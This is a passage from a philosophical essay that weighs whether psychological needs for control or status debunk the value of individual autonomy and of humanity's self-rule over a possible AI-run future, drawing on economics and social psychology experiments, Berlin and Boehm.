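Debunking arguments in ethics assume objectivism, the view that things have their value independently of anyone's attitudes. Kahane notices that, oddly, changing one's mind about what value *is* could therefore oblige one to change one's mind about what is valuable. For example, Greene and Singer's argument has force against an objectivist who opposes utilitarianism, but Bernard Williams, who opposed utilitarianism and also rejected objectivism, had no reason to be persuaded by it.

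A person who rejects objectivism can accept everything the critic says about psychology. On this view, people need to feel in control, so authorship matters to them, and it is valuable because it matters to them. The need for control is part of what makes authorship valuable, so it has not distorted their view of some independent value. The same reply applies to Marta's life and to humanity's future, so the debunking argument fails against both.

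That doesn't make every belief about value safe. Kumar and May observe that any plausible theory leaves room for error and groundless belief, even one that makes moral truth depend on human responses. Some of these theories tie value to what people would care about if they were fully rational. The critic can then ask whether people would stand by their motive after examining it, and the answer may differ between the two values. Someone might be embarrassed to discover that they want humans in charge out of wounded pride, but not mind discovering that they want to choose their own work because they need to feel in control.

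Rejecting objectivism also creates a problem for defenders of authorship. They want to say that Marta is missing something even though she is content with her life, and that future people would be missing something even if none of them cared who steered civilisation. This is harder to say if value comes from what people care about, at least on versions of the view where only the attitudes of the people whose lives are in question count.

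Sharon Street, whose evolutionary argument is among the most discussed, uses this presupposition to argue against objectivism. She argues that if objectivism is true, evolution has probably made nearly all our beliefs about value mistaken. Since that is implausible, she concludes that objectivism is false. A defender of individual autonomy might likewise give up objectivism rather than accept that nobody is justified in valuing a life of their own. According to Klenk, Sauer thinks Street's conclusion follows only if the beliefs at risk matter enough to us. By that standard, rejecting objectivism is much easier to defend when individual autonomy is at stake than when only humanity's self-rule is. Klenk thinks this misreads Street. On his interpretation, objectivism conflicts with the moral knowledge it is supposed to allow, and this epistemic problem doesn't depend on how much we would hate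 to lose the beliefs.

### Debunking both sides

Kahane points out that off-track causes can lie behind both a belief and its denial. Kulveit's essay *The Memetics of AI Successionism* proposes some causes for a view opposed to human self-rule, that AI systems replacing humanity would be desirable, heroic or inevitable. Kulveit says that most people who build advanced AI know the basic arguments that it is dangerous, but would like to be the heroes of their own stories. They may also dread catastrophe, feel sad about becoming obsolete and want to be on the winning side of history. Believing that AI successors are a good thing relieves all of these tensions, so the belief is likely to spread whether or not it is true. Kulveit thinks it is false and gives separate reasons in an appendix.

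One commenter replied that someone could write much the same essay about AI safety. This is the problem of breadth again, because wanting to be the hero of one's own story could explain a safety campaigner's beliefs as well as those of an engineer at an AI company. The essay also explains why an idea spreads through a population, but that alone is not a good reason to think that any particular believer holds it because of that desire. A critic who attributes the defense of human self-rule to a need for control should expect both objections.

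## Does the need for control explain both values?

The causal premise is a psychological claim, so researchers can test it. If a need for control produces people's belief in both individual autonomy and collective self-authorship, people should want control even when it brings them no other gain. Someone who wants control only because it leads to better results has an ordinary practical reason for wanting it. When something threatens people's sense of control, they should also become more attached both to running their own lives and to humanity running its own affairs. If only one attachment grew, that would suggest the two have different causes.

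Economists have mostly tested the first prediction, by asking what individuals will pay to keep control of a decision. Social psychologists have mostly tested the second, by making people feel powerless and observing how they relate to their groups. The two literatures are largely separate, so comparing the two values requires combining evidence from both.

### Paying to keep a decision

In *The intrinsic value of choice*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017) studied a choice that involved no skill. They asked people to pick the better of two coloured shapes. In some rounds the right shape won £10 and the wrong one won nothing. In others the wrong shape lost £10 and the right one lost nothing. Participants had to discover the rule that made some shapes better, if there was one. There was no rule, and everyone was right half the time. After 120 practice rounds, participants could let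 a computer algorithm make each choice, once they had seen how often it was right and its fee. The analysis covers 50 people.

In the rounds with winnings, choosing for oneself amounted to flipping a coin for £10, so it was worth £5 on average. Someone who cared only about money would have used any algorithm whose average return, after its fee, was above £5. But the average participant was indifferent between using the algorithm and choosing for themselves only when that return reached £8.15. The £3.15 difference is the *control premium*, the amount a person will give up to keep the decision. If an algorithm returned £8, for example, the typical participant was slightly more likely to refuse it than to use it, even though using it would have gained them £3 on average.

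Overconfidence explains some of this premium. Participants thought they were right about 57 per cent of the time, which would have made their own choices worth about £5.70. Correcting for each person's estimate reduces the premium to £2.50, still half of what the choice was worth. Participants actually lost less, about £0.71 per choice, because most offers were not so finely balanced. They also seem to have known what they were doing, since their estimates of how well they delegated were accurate on average.

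The premium was at least as large in the rounds with losses, at £3.53 after the same correction. But in *Procedural and economic utilities in consequentialist choice*, DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues (2020) found that having a choice made people report more satisfaction with gains but not with losses. These results are compatible, because people can keep a choice even when having it doesn't make them happier. Still, they suggest that "the need for control" may name several things that usually occur together.

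In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) used a task in which skill did matter. Participants could bet on either themselves or a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. To separate confidence from a wish for control, the experimenters also asked participants how likely they and their partner were to answer correctly. Based on those estimates, participants would have bet on themselves 56.4 per cent of the time if they had wanted only to maximise their money. They did so 64.9 per cent of the time, and the average participant was willing to give up between 8 and 15 per cent of expected earnings for control.

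The premium varied a lot between people. In an earlier version of the paper, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012) reported somewhat different totals, with 108 participants and bets worth $20, and an average premium of $0.62 or $1.19, depending on how they estimated it. On the stricter estimate, 45 of the 69 people whose choices followed a consistent rule had no premium, 18 had a positive one, and 6 would give up money to *avoid* relying on themselves. Most people with no premium who faced a tie still bet on themselves every time, so they may have had a weak preference for control that they wouldn't pay for.

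Almost everyone thinks it matters who runs their life, but many participants never gave up any expected money to bet on themselves. This difference is a problem for the control explanation. If the need for control produces the belief in individual autonomy, it must either be much stronger when a whole life is at stake or be only one of several causes.

### Separating the decision from its results

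Participants might still have kept control for some ordinary reason, such as caution about risk. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) reports an experiment designed to address this possibility. Two people have a stake in a risky project. One, the principal, starts with the right to choose the project and how much effort to spend on it. More effort makes success more likely but costs whoever holds the right. The principal also sets a minimum effort, and the right passes to the other person, the agent, if the agent has chosen at least that much. She does best to set this minimum at the point where she would be equally happy to keep the right or hand it over.

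Later the principal values some lotteries, not knowing that the experimenters built them from her own earlier decisions. One lottery has the same possible payoffs, with the same probabilities, as keeping the right. Another matches the payoffs and probabilities of handing the right to an agent who only just meets her minimum. For each lottery, she states the smallest certain sum she would accept instead. If she had cared only about the payoffs, the two sums should be equal, since she was indifferent between the options. But suppose she asks for 140 points for the first lottery and 160 for the second. She must then have demanded an extra 20 points' worth of results before she would give up the decision, a premium of about 14 per cent.

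The average premium among Bartling and colleagues' Swiss participants was 16.7 per cent. Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2020), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, repeated the experiment in Cologne with 60 principals and got 17.0 per cent. The principal's attitude to risk can't easily explain the premium, because it affects her valuation of both lotteries. Bartling and colleagues also argued against explanations based on loss aversion, concern for the other player and the illusion that one can influence chance.

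The premium was higher when more money was at stake and when the interests of principal and agent were more closely aligned. The second result would be surprising if people kept control to avoid being cheated, since an agent who wants the same project as the principal has little reason to cheat. It fits better with a need for control. Marta's guardian likewise wants what is good for her, and many people still feel that Marta is missing something.

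### What people are paying for

People may place a premium on keeping a decision because they enjoy having power over someone else, dislike being subject to someone else's decisions, or want to carry out their own. Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, tried to separate these motives by changing who would decide if the principal did not. They ran Bartling and colleagues' experiment with students in France and Japan, and analysed 274 principals. Some principals faced a human agent, some faced a computer program, and some faced a program that decided on behalf of a person who received the payoff.

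| Who decides if the principal does not | Motives that could produce a premium | France (points) | Japan (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | Power, independence, self-reliance | 41 | 19 |
| A program, on behalf of a person | Power, self-reliance | 42 | 31 |
| A program, for nobody | Self-reliance | 37 | 41 |

In the last row, the principal has nobody to dominate or be independent of, so Ferreira and colleagues attribute the whole premium there to self-reliance, the desire to carry out one's own decision. It was worth about €0.91 in France, where 100 points paid €2.50. Subtracting one row from another gives the contributions of the other two motives, dominance and independence. Neither made a statistically significant positive contribution in either country. In Japan both estimates were negative, though the evidence for this was weak.

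Neri and Rommeswinkel (2014), in *Decision Rights*, reached a different conclusion using an auction with 244 participants in Cologne. Pairs of players faced two cards, one of which would pay a given player more than the other. Before learning which, one player bid for the right to choose. Suppose the better card paid 75 points and the worse one 25. A player with the right could be sure of 75, while a player without it would get 50 on average, because the other player would choose without knowing which card this player wanted. The right was therefore worth 25 points to someone indifferent to risk. After allowing for players' attitudes to risk, Neri and Rommeswinkel found that players on average valued the right at more than the gain in points it offered. The extra value was about 20 per cent of the difference between the cards, or about 10 points in this example.

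In one version of the auction, the winner's box contained only one card, which paid the higher amount. Winning gave the player no choice, but it stopped the other player from determining the result. By comparing this version with the others, Neri and Rommeswinkel could distinguish a liking for choice from a dislike of interference. They found that dislike of interference best explained the behaviour of 56 to 77 per cent of participants, depending on the version and the statistical model. They found only weak evidence that people wanted power or freedom of choice.

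In both experiments, power over others mattered little to participants, at least when it brought no status or other benefit. The results differ on whether people mainly want to carry out their own decisions or to keep other people's preferences from determining what happens to them. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that the difference may lie in the tasks. Their principals had already made a decision and wanted to see it implemented, which may have displaced any concern about interference. Neri and Rommeswinkel's players bid before they knew which card they would want, so they did not yet have a decision of their own to protect.

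This disagreement matters for collective self-authorship because self-reliance is a good explanation of why Marta would want to choose her own career, but a poor one of why she would want humanity to choose its own future. When eight billion people steer civilisation, hardly anyone gets to carry out their own decision. If Marta cares only about self-reliance, she might not mind much whether other people or AI systems make the decisions she will never make herself.

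Dislike of interference seems more promising, but it can't by itself explain why people would object to rule by AI systems and not by other humans. AI rule would certainly mean that something else settles what happens to people, but in a self-governing humanity, other people's preferences settle almost everything beyond one's private life. To explain the difference, the critic has to add that people regard humanity's decisions as partly their own, and the experiments on decision rights provide no evidence for that.

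A third explanation might extend to groups more easily. According to *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship*, a preference for authorship can explain why people keep control in many experiments. One of its examples is Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's finding that people refuse to use algorithms that predict far better than they do unless they can slightly affect the predicted result. If a small part in a decision satisfies people, perhaps a small part in humanity's decisions would too. However, someone who adjusts a forecast can see the difference they have made, whereas few people can see any difference they make to history.

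In several of these experiments, the alternative was a machine. People in London paid to avoid using algorithms, and people in France and Japan paid to avoid using a program, so the premium does not depend on rivalry with another person. But these machines were very different from the AI systems in the collective case. Ferreira and colleagues' program chose its effort at random, and they compare it to a chance device. Reluctance to leave a decision to chance may be quite different from reluctance to leave it to a system that understands the problem better than any human does. People might see such a system as closer to a trusted doctor or to a master.

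### Two people with one decision

Buffat and colleagues also gave the decision right to teams of two, a very small version of joint authorship. The team members had to agree on every choice and could discuss it in an online chat. The average premium was 17.6 per cent, almost exactly the same as for individuals, so at first sight people value a shared decision as much as one of their own.

The average combines two very different groups. In 21 of the 30 teams, both members were content with how the team made its decisions, and the premium was only 8.6 per cent. In the other nine, at least one member had felt excluded or had given up at some point, and the premium was 38.7 per cent.

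The teams that worked well together were the least reluctant to give up joint authorship, whereas one might expect them to be the most reluctant if people valued it for its own sake. Members of the unhappy teams may have felt they had too little control inside the team, and so become more protective of the control the team still had. That would fit the critic's account, since a frustrated personal need would be producing attachment to a collective decision. But nine teams are very few, and Buffat and colleagues did not create the conflicts experimentally. Teams with stubborn members might have both quarrelled more and refused to delegate, without either causing the other.

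### Control regained through a group

Group-based control theory, developed by the psychologist Immo Fritsche and others, most directly links personal control to collective agency. According to *Agency Through the We*, people who feel they lack control over their lives can regain a sense of control by identifying with a group that gets things done. This may be why people keep acting on problems such as climate change that no individual can solve. In the Association for Psychological Science's account, *'Not Me, but We'*, people's sense of control rests partly on who they are as group members, so they can feel capable when their group pursues its goals effectively and autonomously.

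Stollberg, Fritsche and Bäcker (2015), in *Striving for group agency*, tested this in three experiments, the first with 93 participants. Threatening people's sense of personal control made them more attracted to groups that they saw as coherent and capable of coordinated action, but not to groups that seemed to lack this capacity. DFG's *Control Motivation and Collective Identity*, a German research funder's summary of a project on the theory, reports more than 20 studies, most of them experiments. In these studies, people under threat identified more with effective groups, and also followed their groups' norms more closely or joined in collective action.

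This is the best evidence that one need could explain both values. It suggests that a group can partly satisfy a person's wish for personal control. The theory predicts that if an AI system took away people's control over their work and prospects, many would turn to a group that could act on their behalf.

But it is unclear whether that group would be humanity. According to the theory, people turn to groups that can act, and humanity has too few shared institutions to act well as a group. People who feel powerless may turn instead to a nation, a union or a religious movement, and these could well want to use AI against one another. Even a strong need for control would then do little to explain why anyone values the self-authorship of the whole species. Jagiellonian University's *The impact of control deprivation on intergroup relations*, a plan for a research project, comes closer to the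 case that the critic needs. The project would study whether people who lack control will cooperate with other groups, join them, or see themselves as part of a wider category. A powerful non-human rival might make people feel for the first time that humanity is a single group, but that is speculation.

A group can also be effective without governing itself. DFG reports that people reminded of their lack of control became more supportive of social hierarchies, as well as of social change, but only when these implied that their own group could act collectively. So people who feel powerless may be content with a strong leader who makes the group effective. Collective self-authorship requires more, since a human tyrant would not provide it. The need that Fritsche and colleagues describe might explain why people want somebody on their side to be in charge, without explaining why it should matter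 that many people share in the decisions.

### Help from outside

A rival theory, compensatory control, has almost the opposite implication for AI. On this view, people who lack personal control want reassurance that the world is orderly, and they can get it from a powerful agent outside themselves. Cichocka et al. (2017) cite work by Aaron Kay and colleagues in which a loss of personal control led people to support interventionist governments, and work by Fritsche and colleagues in which it led people to favour their own group. Either theory could explain the support for governments, since people may think of a government as their own group's instrument or as an external protector.

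If compensatory control were the full explanation, the need for control could make people *welcome* AI rule. A competent system that ended war and disease would make the world much more orderly, and people who felt powerless might be the first to support it. The critic would then have the psychology backwards, because the same need that makes Marta want to choose her career would make her happy to let AI run civilisation.

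The evidence for compensatory control has weakened, however. In a well-known experiment, Kay and colleagues found that people reminded of their lack of control believed more strongly in a God who controls events. Suzanne Hoogeveen and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2018 with large samples in the Netherlands and the United States, using a method they had fixed in advance, and found no such effect. They did not test the claim about governments, so their result does not refute it. But the finding about God was one of the theory's central results, and DFG describes a follow-up project to establish whether compensatory control plays any role in how people cope with helplessness.

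The failure removes one obstacle for the critic but does not support the critic's argument. It is also a reason to be careful with group-based control theory, because experimenters in both traditions often try to change people's sense of control with a brief reminder or writing task. If these tasks do not reliably work, group-based control theory needs large replications of its own.

Frank Kachanoff and colleagues studied how the group influences the person, the reverse of what Fritsche studied. In *The Chains on All My People Are the Chains on Me* (2019), they reported that people who think other groups are restricting their own group's freedom also feel less autonomous personally. They use "freedom" to mean a group's ability to define and express its own identity, which a state restricts when, for example, it suppresses a minority's language or customs. Such restrictions usually affect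 daily life, so it isn't surprising that people living under them feel less free.

This finding mostly supports the view that people's feelings about the two values are connected. Defenders of collective self-authorship can use it too, because we would expect the same finding if taking part in a self-governing group were part of running one's own life. But it does not show how people would feel in the imagined AI civilisation, where they keep their private choices. Perhaps most would feel as autonomous as they do now.

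### Wanting to choose and believing that choice matters

None of these researchers measured the beliefs that the critic wants to debunk. Economists say that a decision right has "intrinsic value" to someone who will give up some expected payoff to keep it. This describes what the person wants, and people often want things without believing that they have final value. Someone may pay extra for a window seat without believing that sitting by the window has final value. Similarly, participants who kept choosing between meaningless shapes might have said, if asked, that their preference was a little silly.

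The preference might still produce the belief. People who feel reluctant to hand over their decisions may conclude that deciding has value, much as people who feel disgust at an act may conclude that it is wrong. But someone who grew up thinking that adults should make their own decisions may feel uneasy about delegating *because* of that belief, and so pay a premium to avoid it. The experiments on decision rights cannot distinguish between these possibilities, because they varied who would decide, what was at stake and how much participants knew, but not anyone's need for control.

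Neri and Rommeswinkel gave participants a questionnaire about whether they, other people or chance controlled their lives. They did not find strong evidence that people who felt controlled by others were systematically keener to keep decisions for themselves. The experiments therefore provide good evidence that individuals will pay for control when it brings no gain, but little evidence that they want it more when they feel they lack it. A better-known finding, which Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues mention, suggests that they do. People tend to defy commands that take away their choices (*reactance*), which looks like a response to threatened control.

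The experiments also differ greatly from the cases in dispute. A choice between shapes takes a few seconds and has no lasting consequences, while a career shapes a person's friendships, abilities and view of themselves. It is unclear whether the need for control is stronger or weaker in these larger choices. Bartling and colleagues' participants paid more when the stakes were higher, which suggests that the need might be powerful in decisions that affect a whole life. But most people willingly leave heart surgery to a surgeon. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues expect the value of choosing to vary with the person, the culture and the kind of decision, and to fall when choosing is unpleasant.

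The evidence for collective self-authorship is even less direct. Identifying strongly with a group doesn't show that a participant thinks the group's control over its future is valuable apart from its results. People who join a climate movement when they feel helpless may simply want a cooler planet. The critic has to show that a threat to personal control makes people identify with humanity in particular, that this identification leads them to want humanity in charge, and that they then come to believe that humanity's control has final value. Fritsche and colleagues have provided some evidence for a more general version of the first step, but the other two are plausible guesses.

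### The belief that the evidence reaches first

The control explanation is better supported for individual autonomy than for collective self-authorship, though it is far from established for either. Researchers in several countries have found that people give up money to keep making their own decisions, and the most careful of them distinguished this preference from a desire for better results. A need for control could therefore plausibly explain at least part of why people value running their own lives. For collective self-authorship, the critic has an interesting theory about groups but no direct evidence about humanity as a whole.

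This is a problem for the critic, who meant to debunk collective self-authorship. If the critic cites the control premium as proof that people crave control for no good reason, the proof applies to Marta before it applies to the species. If the critic cites group-based control instead, then on that theory people turn to groups because their *personal* control is under threat. The wish for a powerful group is then a by-product of the need that makes people want to run their own lives. Either way, the critic can't easily describe the cause as "a wish for control through one's group" without also casting doubt on individual autonomy.

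The defender can succeed even if the two cases don't match perfectly, as long as any evidence strong enough to establish the control explanation for humanity would also establish it for persons. At the moment that seems likely, but it isn't certain, because the need for control could still explain more of the belief about humanity than of the belief about persons. A large premium in the laboratory shows that a motive exists, but not how much of anyone's considered belief depends on it.

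To exploit this gap, a critic would have to ask people with little need for control about both cases. If they still thought that Marta was missing something, but didn't care who ran civilisation, the control explanation would debunk only the collective value. Owens and colleagues' results suggest that people with little need for control would not be hard to find, since many of their participants paid nothing for it.

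## Does the wish for status explain both values?

A need for control can make someone reluctant to leave a decision to a coin, but a concern for status involves comparing oneself with others, so it should matter most when another party is in charge. Concern for status also explains more naturally than a need for control why people want their *group* to rule itself. When a large colony becomes independent, hardly any of its inhabitants gain much control over events, but all of them stop belonging to a subject people.

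### Misrule by one's own people

The philosopher and historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin made this point about nations and classes. In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, first given as a lecture in 1958, Berlin (1969) distinguished negative liberty, which is room to act without interference, from positive liberty, which concerns who or what controls a person. In a section called "The Search for Status", he discussed something else that people often call liberty, the wish for status.

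His argument starts with individuals. Much of what a person is depends on how other people see them. Nobody could be a merchant or a convict alone on an island, because these descriptions only apply within a society that recognises them. So when people complain of being unfree, they are often objecting that others ignore them, patronise them or treat them as a statistic, even if nobody is stopping them from doing anything. They want others to take their will into account because they are entitled to that consideration.

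Berlin says the same about groups. Oppressed classes and nations often want recognition as "an independent source of human activity" and resent guidance "with however light a hand". This recognition has to come from the society to which a person feels they belong. People may therefore prefer a bully from their own nation or class to a tolerant and capable ruler from a higher and remoter group, because the bully at least sees them as a rival and so as an equal. Berlin's example is the citizen of a newly independent Asian or African state who complains less about rude officials of his own nation than about the "cautious, just, gentle, well meaning administrator" who came before them.

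That administrator is much like the AI systems in the imagined future. If Berlin is right about colonial subjects, people might object to excellent AI rule, and prefer much worse human rule, because they find it humiliating to have an outsider in charge. This version of the status explanation is far more respectable than one based only on wounded pride.

Berlin then denies that a wish for recognition is a wish for liberty. People who want liberty, in either of his two senses, want to hold off something, such as an intruder, a despot or their own irrational fears, whereas those who want recognition want to be closer to others, through mutual understanding and a shared life. He calls this "something akin to, but not itself, freedom", and he thinks that confusing the two allows people to submit to a dictator and still claim that he has liberated them. This distinction seems to let the critic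 argue that the wish for collective self-rule comes from a craving for status, while individual liberty is a different ideal with a different source.

However, Berlin distinguished the two ideals without claiming that either was worthless. He says people need recognition no less profoundly than they need liberty, and he criticises liberals of his day for overlooking the variety of basic human needs. A critic who uses his psychological account still has to argue that a craving for recognition has no bearing on what is valuable.

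Berlin's examples are also about nations, classes, races and professions, never about humanity as a whole. Colonial administrators were human too, but that did not comfort the people they governed. For Berlin's explanation to cover the whole species, people would have to see all other humans as members of their own group and AI systems as outsiders. Some might well do so, but others might find rule by a machine with no nationality less humiliating than rule by a rival country.

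### The same concern in Mill

John Stuart Mill wrote the best-known defence of individual liberty. Berlin thinks Mill officially conceives of liberty as non-interference, but he notices that many of Mill's reasons for wanting it have little to do with non-interference. Mill admired boldness, nonconformity and strong characters who don't need society's instructors. Berlin thinks this admiration has much to do with people's desire not to have their personalities "set at too low a value". He even uses Mill's phrase "pagan self-assertion" to describe what subject nations want, though they want it in a collective form.

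Berlin makes a similar point about paternalism. Kant called it the greatest despotism imaginable, even though a paternalist may be much kinder than a tyrant. Berlin's explanation is that paternalism insults a person's conception of themselves as a human being who is determined to make their own life. Marta's guardian never bullies her, but the arrangement insults her in the same way, because it implies that her opinion about her own career isn't worth asking for. People who feel that Marta is missing something may be responding to that insult.

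So a critic who cites Berlin to explain the collective value will find that Berlin explains Mill's famous case for the individual value in much the same way. This supports the parity premise but doesn't establish it, because Berlin treats concern for standing as only one of Mill's reasons. Mill also argued that without liberty the truth would not come to light and civilisation could not advance, and someone could accept those arguments without caring about their own standing.

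The critic can't use Berlin's distinction between status and liberty to save part of individual autonomy, because the part of individual liberty that depends least on status is non-interference, and non-interference isn't authorship. For example, Marta's guardian could arrange her life almost entirely through persuasion and well-placed opportunities, without ever forbidding her anything.

The critic needs to separate Marta's self-rule from humanity's, and Berlin's distinction doesn't do this either. In a 1962 television interview, transcribed on the *Two Concepts of Liberty* page of the Berlin archive at Wolfson College, Oxford, he described the second kind of freedom as the wish to govern oneself and not have other people push one around. The source of authority must then lie "in me – or in us, if we're talking about a community". Self-rule by a person and self-rule by a people both count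 as this kind of freedom, which he saw no way to reconcile with the liberal idea of leaving each person as much room as possible.

### Three things called status

"Status" covers at least three things that a person might want:

- *Ranking above others.* A person wants to be superior to somebody.
- *Not ranking below others.* A person wants to have no superior, and would be satisfied with equality.
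- *Recognition as an agent.* A person wants others to treat their will as something that counts.

Rank and recognition do not always go together. A child king ranks above everyone in the country, but a regent makes all his decisions without anyone asking for his opinion. A junior surgeon ranks below the head of her department, but the head may listen carefully to her and would not try to choose her husband. Berlin writes mostly about recognition, though he moves easily between it and equality because the people he describes want others to recognise them *as equals*.

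The critics' original explanation, that people hate to rank below anyone, is about the wish not to be inferior. But it gets some of its force from the wish to be superior, which sounds discreditable, unlike a wish for recognition. Whether an objection to inferiority causes the belief is a separate question from whether that objection could be morally sound.

### Bands that kept bullies down

The anthropologist Christopher Boehm thinks that people's resistance to having superiors is very old. In *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), he asked why nomadic hunter-gatherers live as political equals when the African great apes, our closest relatives, live in hierarchies. He thinks hunter-gatherers also want to dominate, but instead of letting a strong individual bully the rest, as happens in ape groups, the potential victims form a coalition to keep down anyone who tries to take charge. According to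 American Scientist's review of the book, Boehm coined the term "reverse dominance hierarchy" so that readers would not mistake these societies for ones without competition or order.

The coalition works partly through morality. Members of the band agree that bossing others around is wrong, and they punish it together. The punishment can be severe. Cofnas (2020) points out in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs* that hunter-gatherers often take a threat of expulsion as a death threat, because they have few chances to join another band.

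The coalition protects each member's personal autonomy. Boehm argues that the weak must keep dominating the strong to remain autonomous and equal. Notes on Boehm from Southern Illinois University Edwardsville sum up the psychology as "Dominate if possible, but by all means avoid being dominated." A person with this attitude would like to rank above others but cares more about not ranking below them. Since few people can be at the top, most will settle for an arrangement in which nobody is at the top.

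A critic could apply this to AI. A system that runs civilisation, and that no group can overrule, would be the most powerful would-be dominator of all, and people may resist it as their ancestors resisted bullies. But if this explains why people want humanity in charge, it explains even better why they want to run their own lives. In Boehm's account, people join forces to protect their independence, so resistance to domination also lies behind the wish for individual autonomy. The AI systems in the imagined future leave people's jobs, homes and friendships alone, whereas Marta's guardian interferes with hers and is therefore closer to the kind of ruler that the coalition existed to stop.

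Boehm's evidence about early humans is indirect. He began a large survey of published studies of hunter-gatherers and tribal peoples in 1982, and from 1984 he also studied wild chimpanzees. He reasons from living foragers and apes to humans who left no record of their politics. He calls the ethnographic evidence slim and says that anyone who studies Paleolithic politics has to work by triangulation. Foragers who survived into the twentieth century might differ from those of 12,000 years ago in ways that nobody can now check.

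Another problem is whose independence the bands protected. Boehm says that equality among hunter-gatherers quite often applies more to men than to women, though the women have far more political influence than women in ancient Athens did. A disposition that evolved to protect men from other men does not easily explain why people think that Marta should choose her own career.

Boehm's theory must also account for the last five thousand years, in which most people have lived under chiefs, kings and other rulers. He argues that human political nature is ambivalent, with tendencies that favour hierarchy and tendencies that oppose it. That is plausible, but it makes his theory less useful to the critic. If human nature is compatible with both a foraging band and an absolute monarchy, it can't explain on its own why a particular person today believes that authorship matters for its own sake.

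Cofnas raises a more general difficulty for explaining moral beliefs by instincts. He rejects the popular theory that the incest taboo comes from an evolved aversion to sex with people one grew up with. The aversion is to childhood housemates and concerns only a person's own behaviour, whereas the taboo is about siblings and applies to everyone. He suspects that many other evolutionary explanations of morality have the same two gaps.

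The explanation of authorship also requires several steps. The disposition Boehm describes makes people resent being bossed around. The belief about Marta concerns a contented stranger whom nobody is bossing around. To reach that belief, people must extend their resentment to other people's lives and come to value authorship as well as object to bosses. To reach the belief about humanity, they must also think of the species as something that can have a boss. At each step, culture and argument have more chance to shape the belief, and the disposition explains less of it.

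Cofnas accepts Boehm's picture of the band but thinks its members deliberately designed their rules to preserve individual autonomy and advance their common interests. As evidence that groups can do this, he cites experiments by Elinor Ostrom and colleagues in which players shared a common resource. In two of them, players who could talk before the first round quickly agreed on how much to invest and how to punish anyone who broke the agreement, and they achieved about 95 per cent of the possible return. If hunter-gatherers made their rules in a similar way, then people's reasons for the rules were also part of the cause, and dislike of bullies would explain less than the causal premise requires.

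### Power over others or freedom from them

Joris Lammers and colleagues (2016) tested something close to the difference between ranking above others and not ranking below them. They asked whether people who want power want to control others or to escape others' control. Across nine studies, they found that gaining autonomy satisfied the desire for power, but gaining influence over others did not.

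Benefits Canada's *Autonomy cited as key factor in improving job satisfaction* describes an experiment in which half the participants imagined having a job with a lot of independence, which they could exchange for one managing a team. The other half imagined managing people and could exchange this for independence. The promotion to manager came with a new title but no extra money, according to a New York Magazine extract on the *Aktuelles* page of C-SEB, a Cologne research centre. Of those who started with independence, 74 per cent refused the promotion, while 62 per cent of those who started as managers gave up the role for independence. Most people in both groups chose independence, though they were somewhat more likely to if they already had it.

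This is only modest evidence about status. The jobs were imaginary, and someone might refuse to manage a team because managing is tiresome. Still, if most participants had badly wanted to rank above others, the managers should have been more eager to keep their subordinates.

Leach, Weick and Lammers describe two of the nine studies in more detail in *Does Influence Beget Autonomy?* One had 205 participants in the United States and the other had 181 in India. Participants recalled a time when they had controlled other people, had no control over other people, been controlled by others, or been free of others' control. They then rated how much influence they had had over others and over what happened to themselves. Leach and colleagues combined these ratings with those from a similar study of 112 people and new data from 298 students.

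People who remembered controlling others did not report significantly more autonomy than people who remembered having no control over others. Their sense of autonomy was about the same as in neutral episodes, such as the students' last grocery trip. But people who remembered having no control over others felt much more autonomous than people who remembered others controlling them, by more than one standard deviation. This suggests that being controlled threatens a person's sense of running their own life, but having no control over others does not.

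These results rely on memories, and a person who remembers being under someone's control will almost inevitably report having had little control themselves. *Replication of Study 1 in "Differentiating Social and Personal Power"* repeated an earlier experiment by Lammers and two colleagues on the same distinction, with 295 participants instead of 113. It partly reproduced their results on stereotyping but not those on behavioural approach (roughly, people's readiness to pursue rewards). That experiment wasn't about why people want power, so the failure doesn't directly undermine the later studies.

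A recent experiment shows that some people want power over others for its own sake. In *Who wants Power?*, Gomez-Martinez and Herz (2025) recruited 1,800 people in six countries. Each participant first made choices about two strangers' earnings, such as whether both should get 2,000 points or one should get 3,000 and the other a smaller amount. The experimenters adjusted the smaller amount to find two options that the participant valued equally. The participant could then pay to choose between those options for two new strangers, or let someone else choose. Paying to choose had no practical benefit and brought no prestige, because the participant didn't mind which option the strangers got, neither option affected the participant's own earnings, and the choice was private.

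The experimenters could find such a pair of options for 1,514 people. Of these, 41.4 per cent would pay to choose, 39.8 per cent would not pay either way, and 18.8 per cent would pay to avoid choosing. Those who would pay to choose gave up 8.2 per cent of their endowment on average. So the desire for influence over others is fairly common, even though Lammers and colleagues found that it isn't the main reason people want power.

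But the people who had more of this desire also held views that conflict with collective self-authorship. They tended to put less weight on equality, were more likely to approve of strong leaders and army rule, and were less likely to think that democracy is a good way to govern. They also scored higher on social dominance orientation, a preference for some groups to rank above others. Someone like this may want humans to stay above AI systems, but might be happy for one human to rule all the others. Humanity as a whole would then not be shaping its future, so a desire for rank seems to explain a belief in human supremacy better than a belief in collective self-authorship. These findings are correlations, though, and the questions were about human leaders.

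The status and control explanations may also overlap. *Power and Choice* proposes that the desire for power over others and the desire for personal choice both come from a need for personal control, so people who lack one will want the other more. Leach and colleagues cite this work as evidence that gaining autonomy can satisfy a general need for power. If so, part of what looks like a concern for status is a need for control, and the critic can't count the two explanations as independent evidence.

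### Which kind of status explains which value

The three kinds of status differ in how well they explain each value.

| What a person wants | Running one's own life | Humanity shaping its future |
|---|---|---|
| To rank above others | Explains little, since Marta need not be above anyone | Could explain a wish for humans to stay on top |
| Not to rank below others | Explains dislike of a guardian | Explains dislike of AI rule, if people feel that it makes them inferiors |
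| Recognition as an agent | Explains why kind paternalism offends | Explains it if people want recognition for humanity as a group |

Only the first row gives the critic much hope of selective debunking. Humans have long ranked above every other species, and a person could be proud of this without caring who chooses Marta's career. If pride in the species is what makes people want humanity in charge, the critic can debunk the collective belief and leave the individual one alone. The other two rows apply to both values and have more evidence, including Berlin's observations about colonial rule and the promotion that most people turned down.

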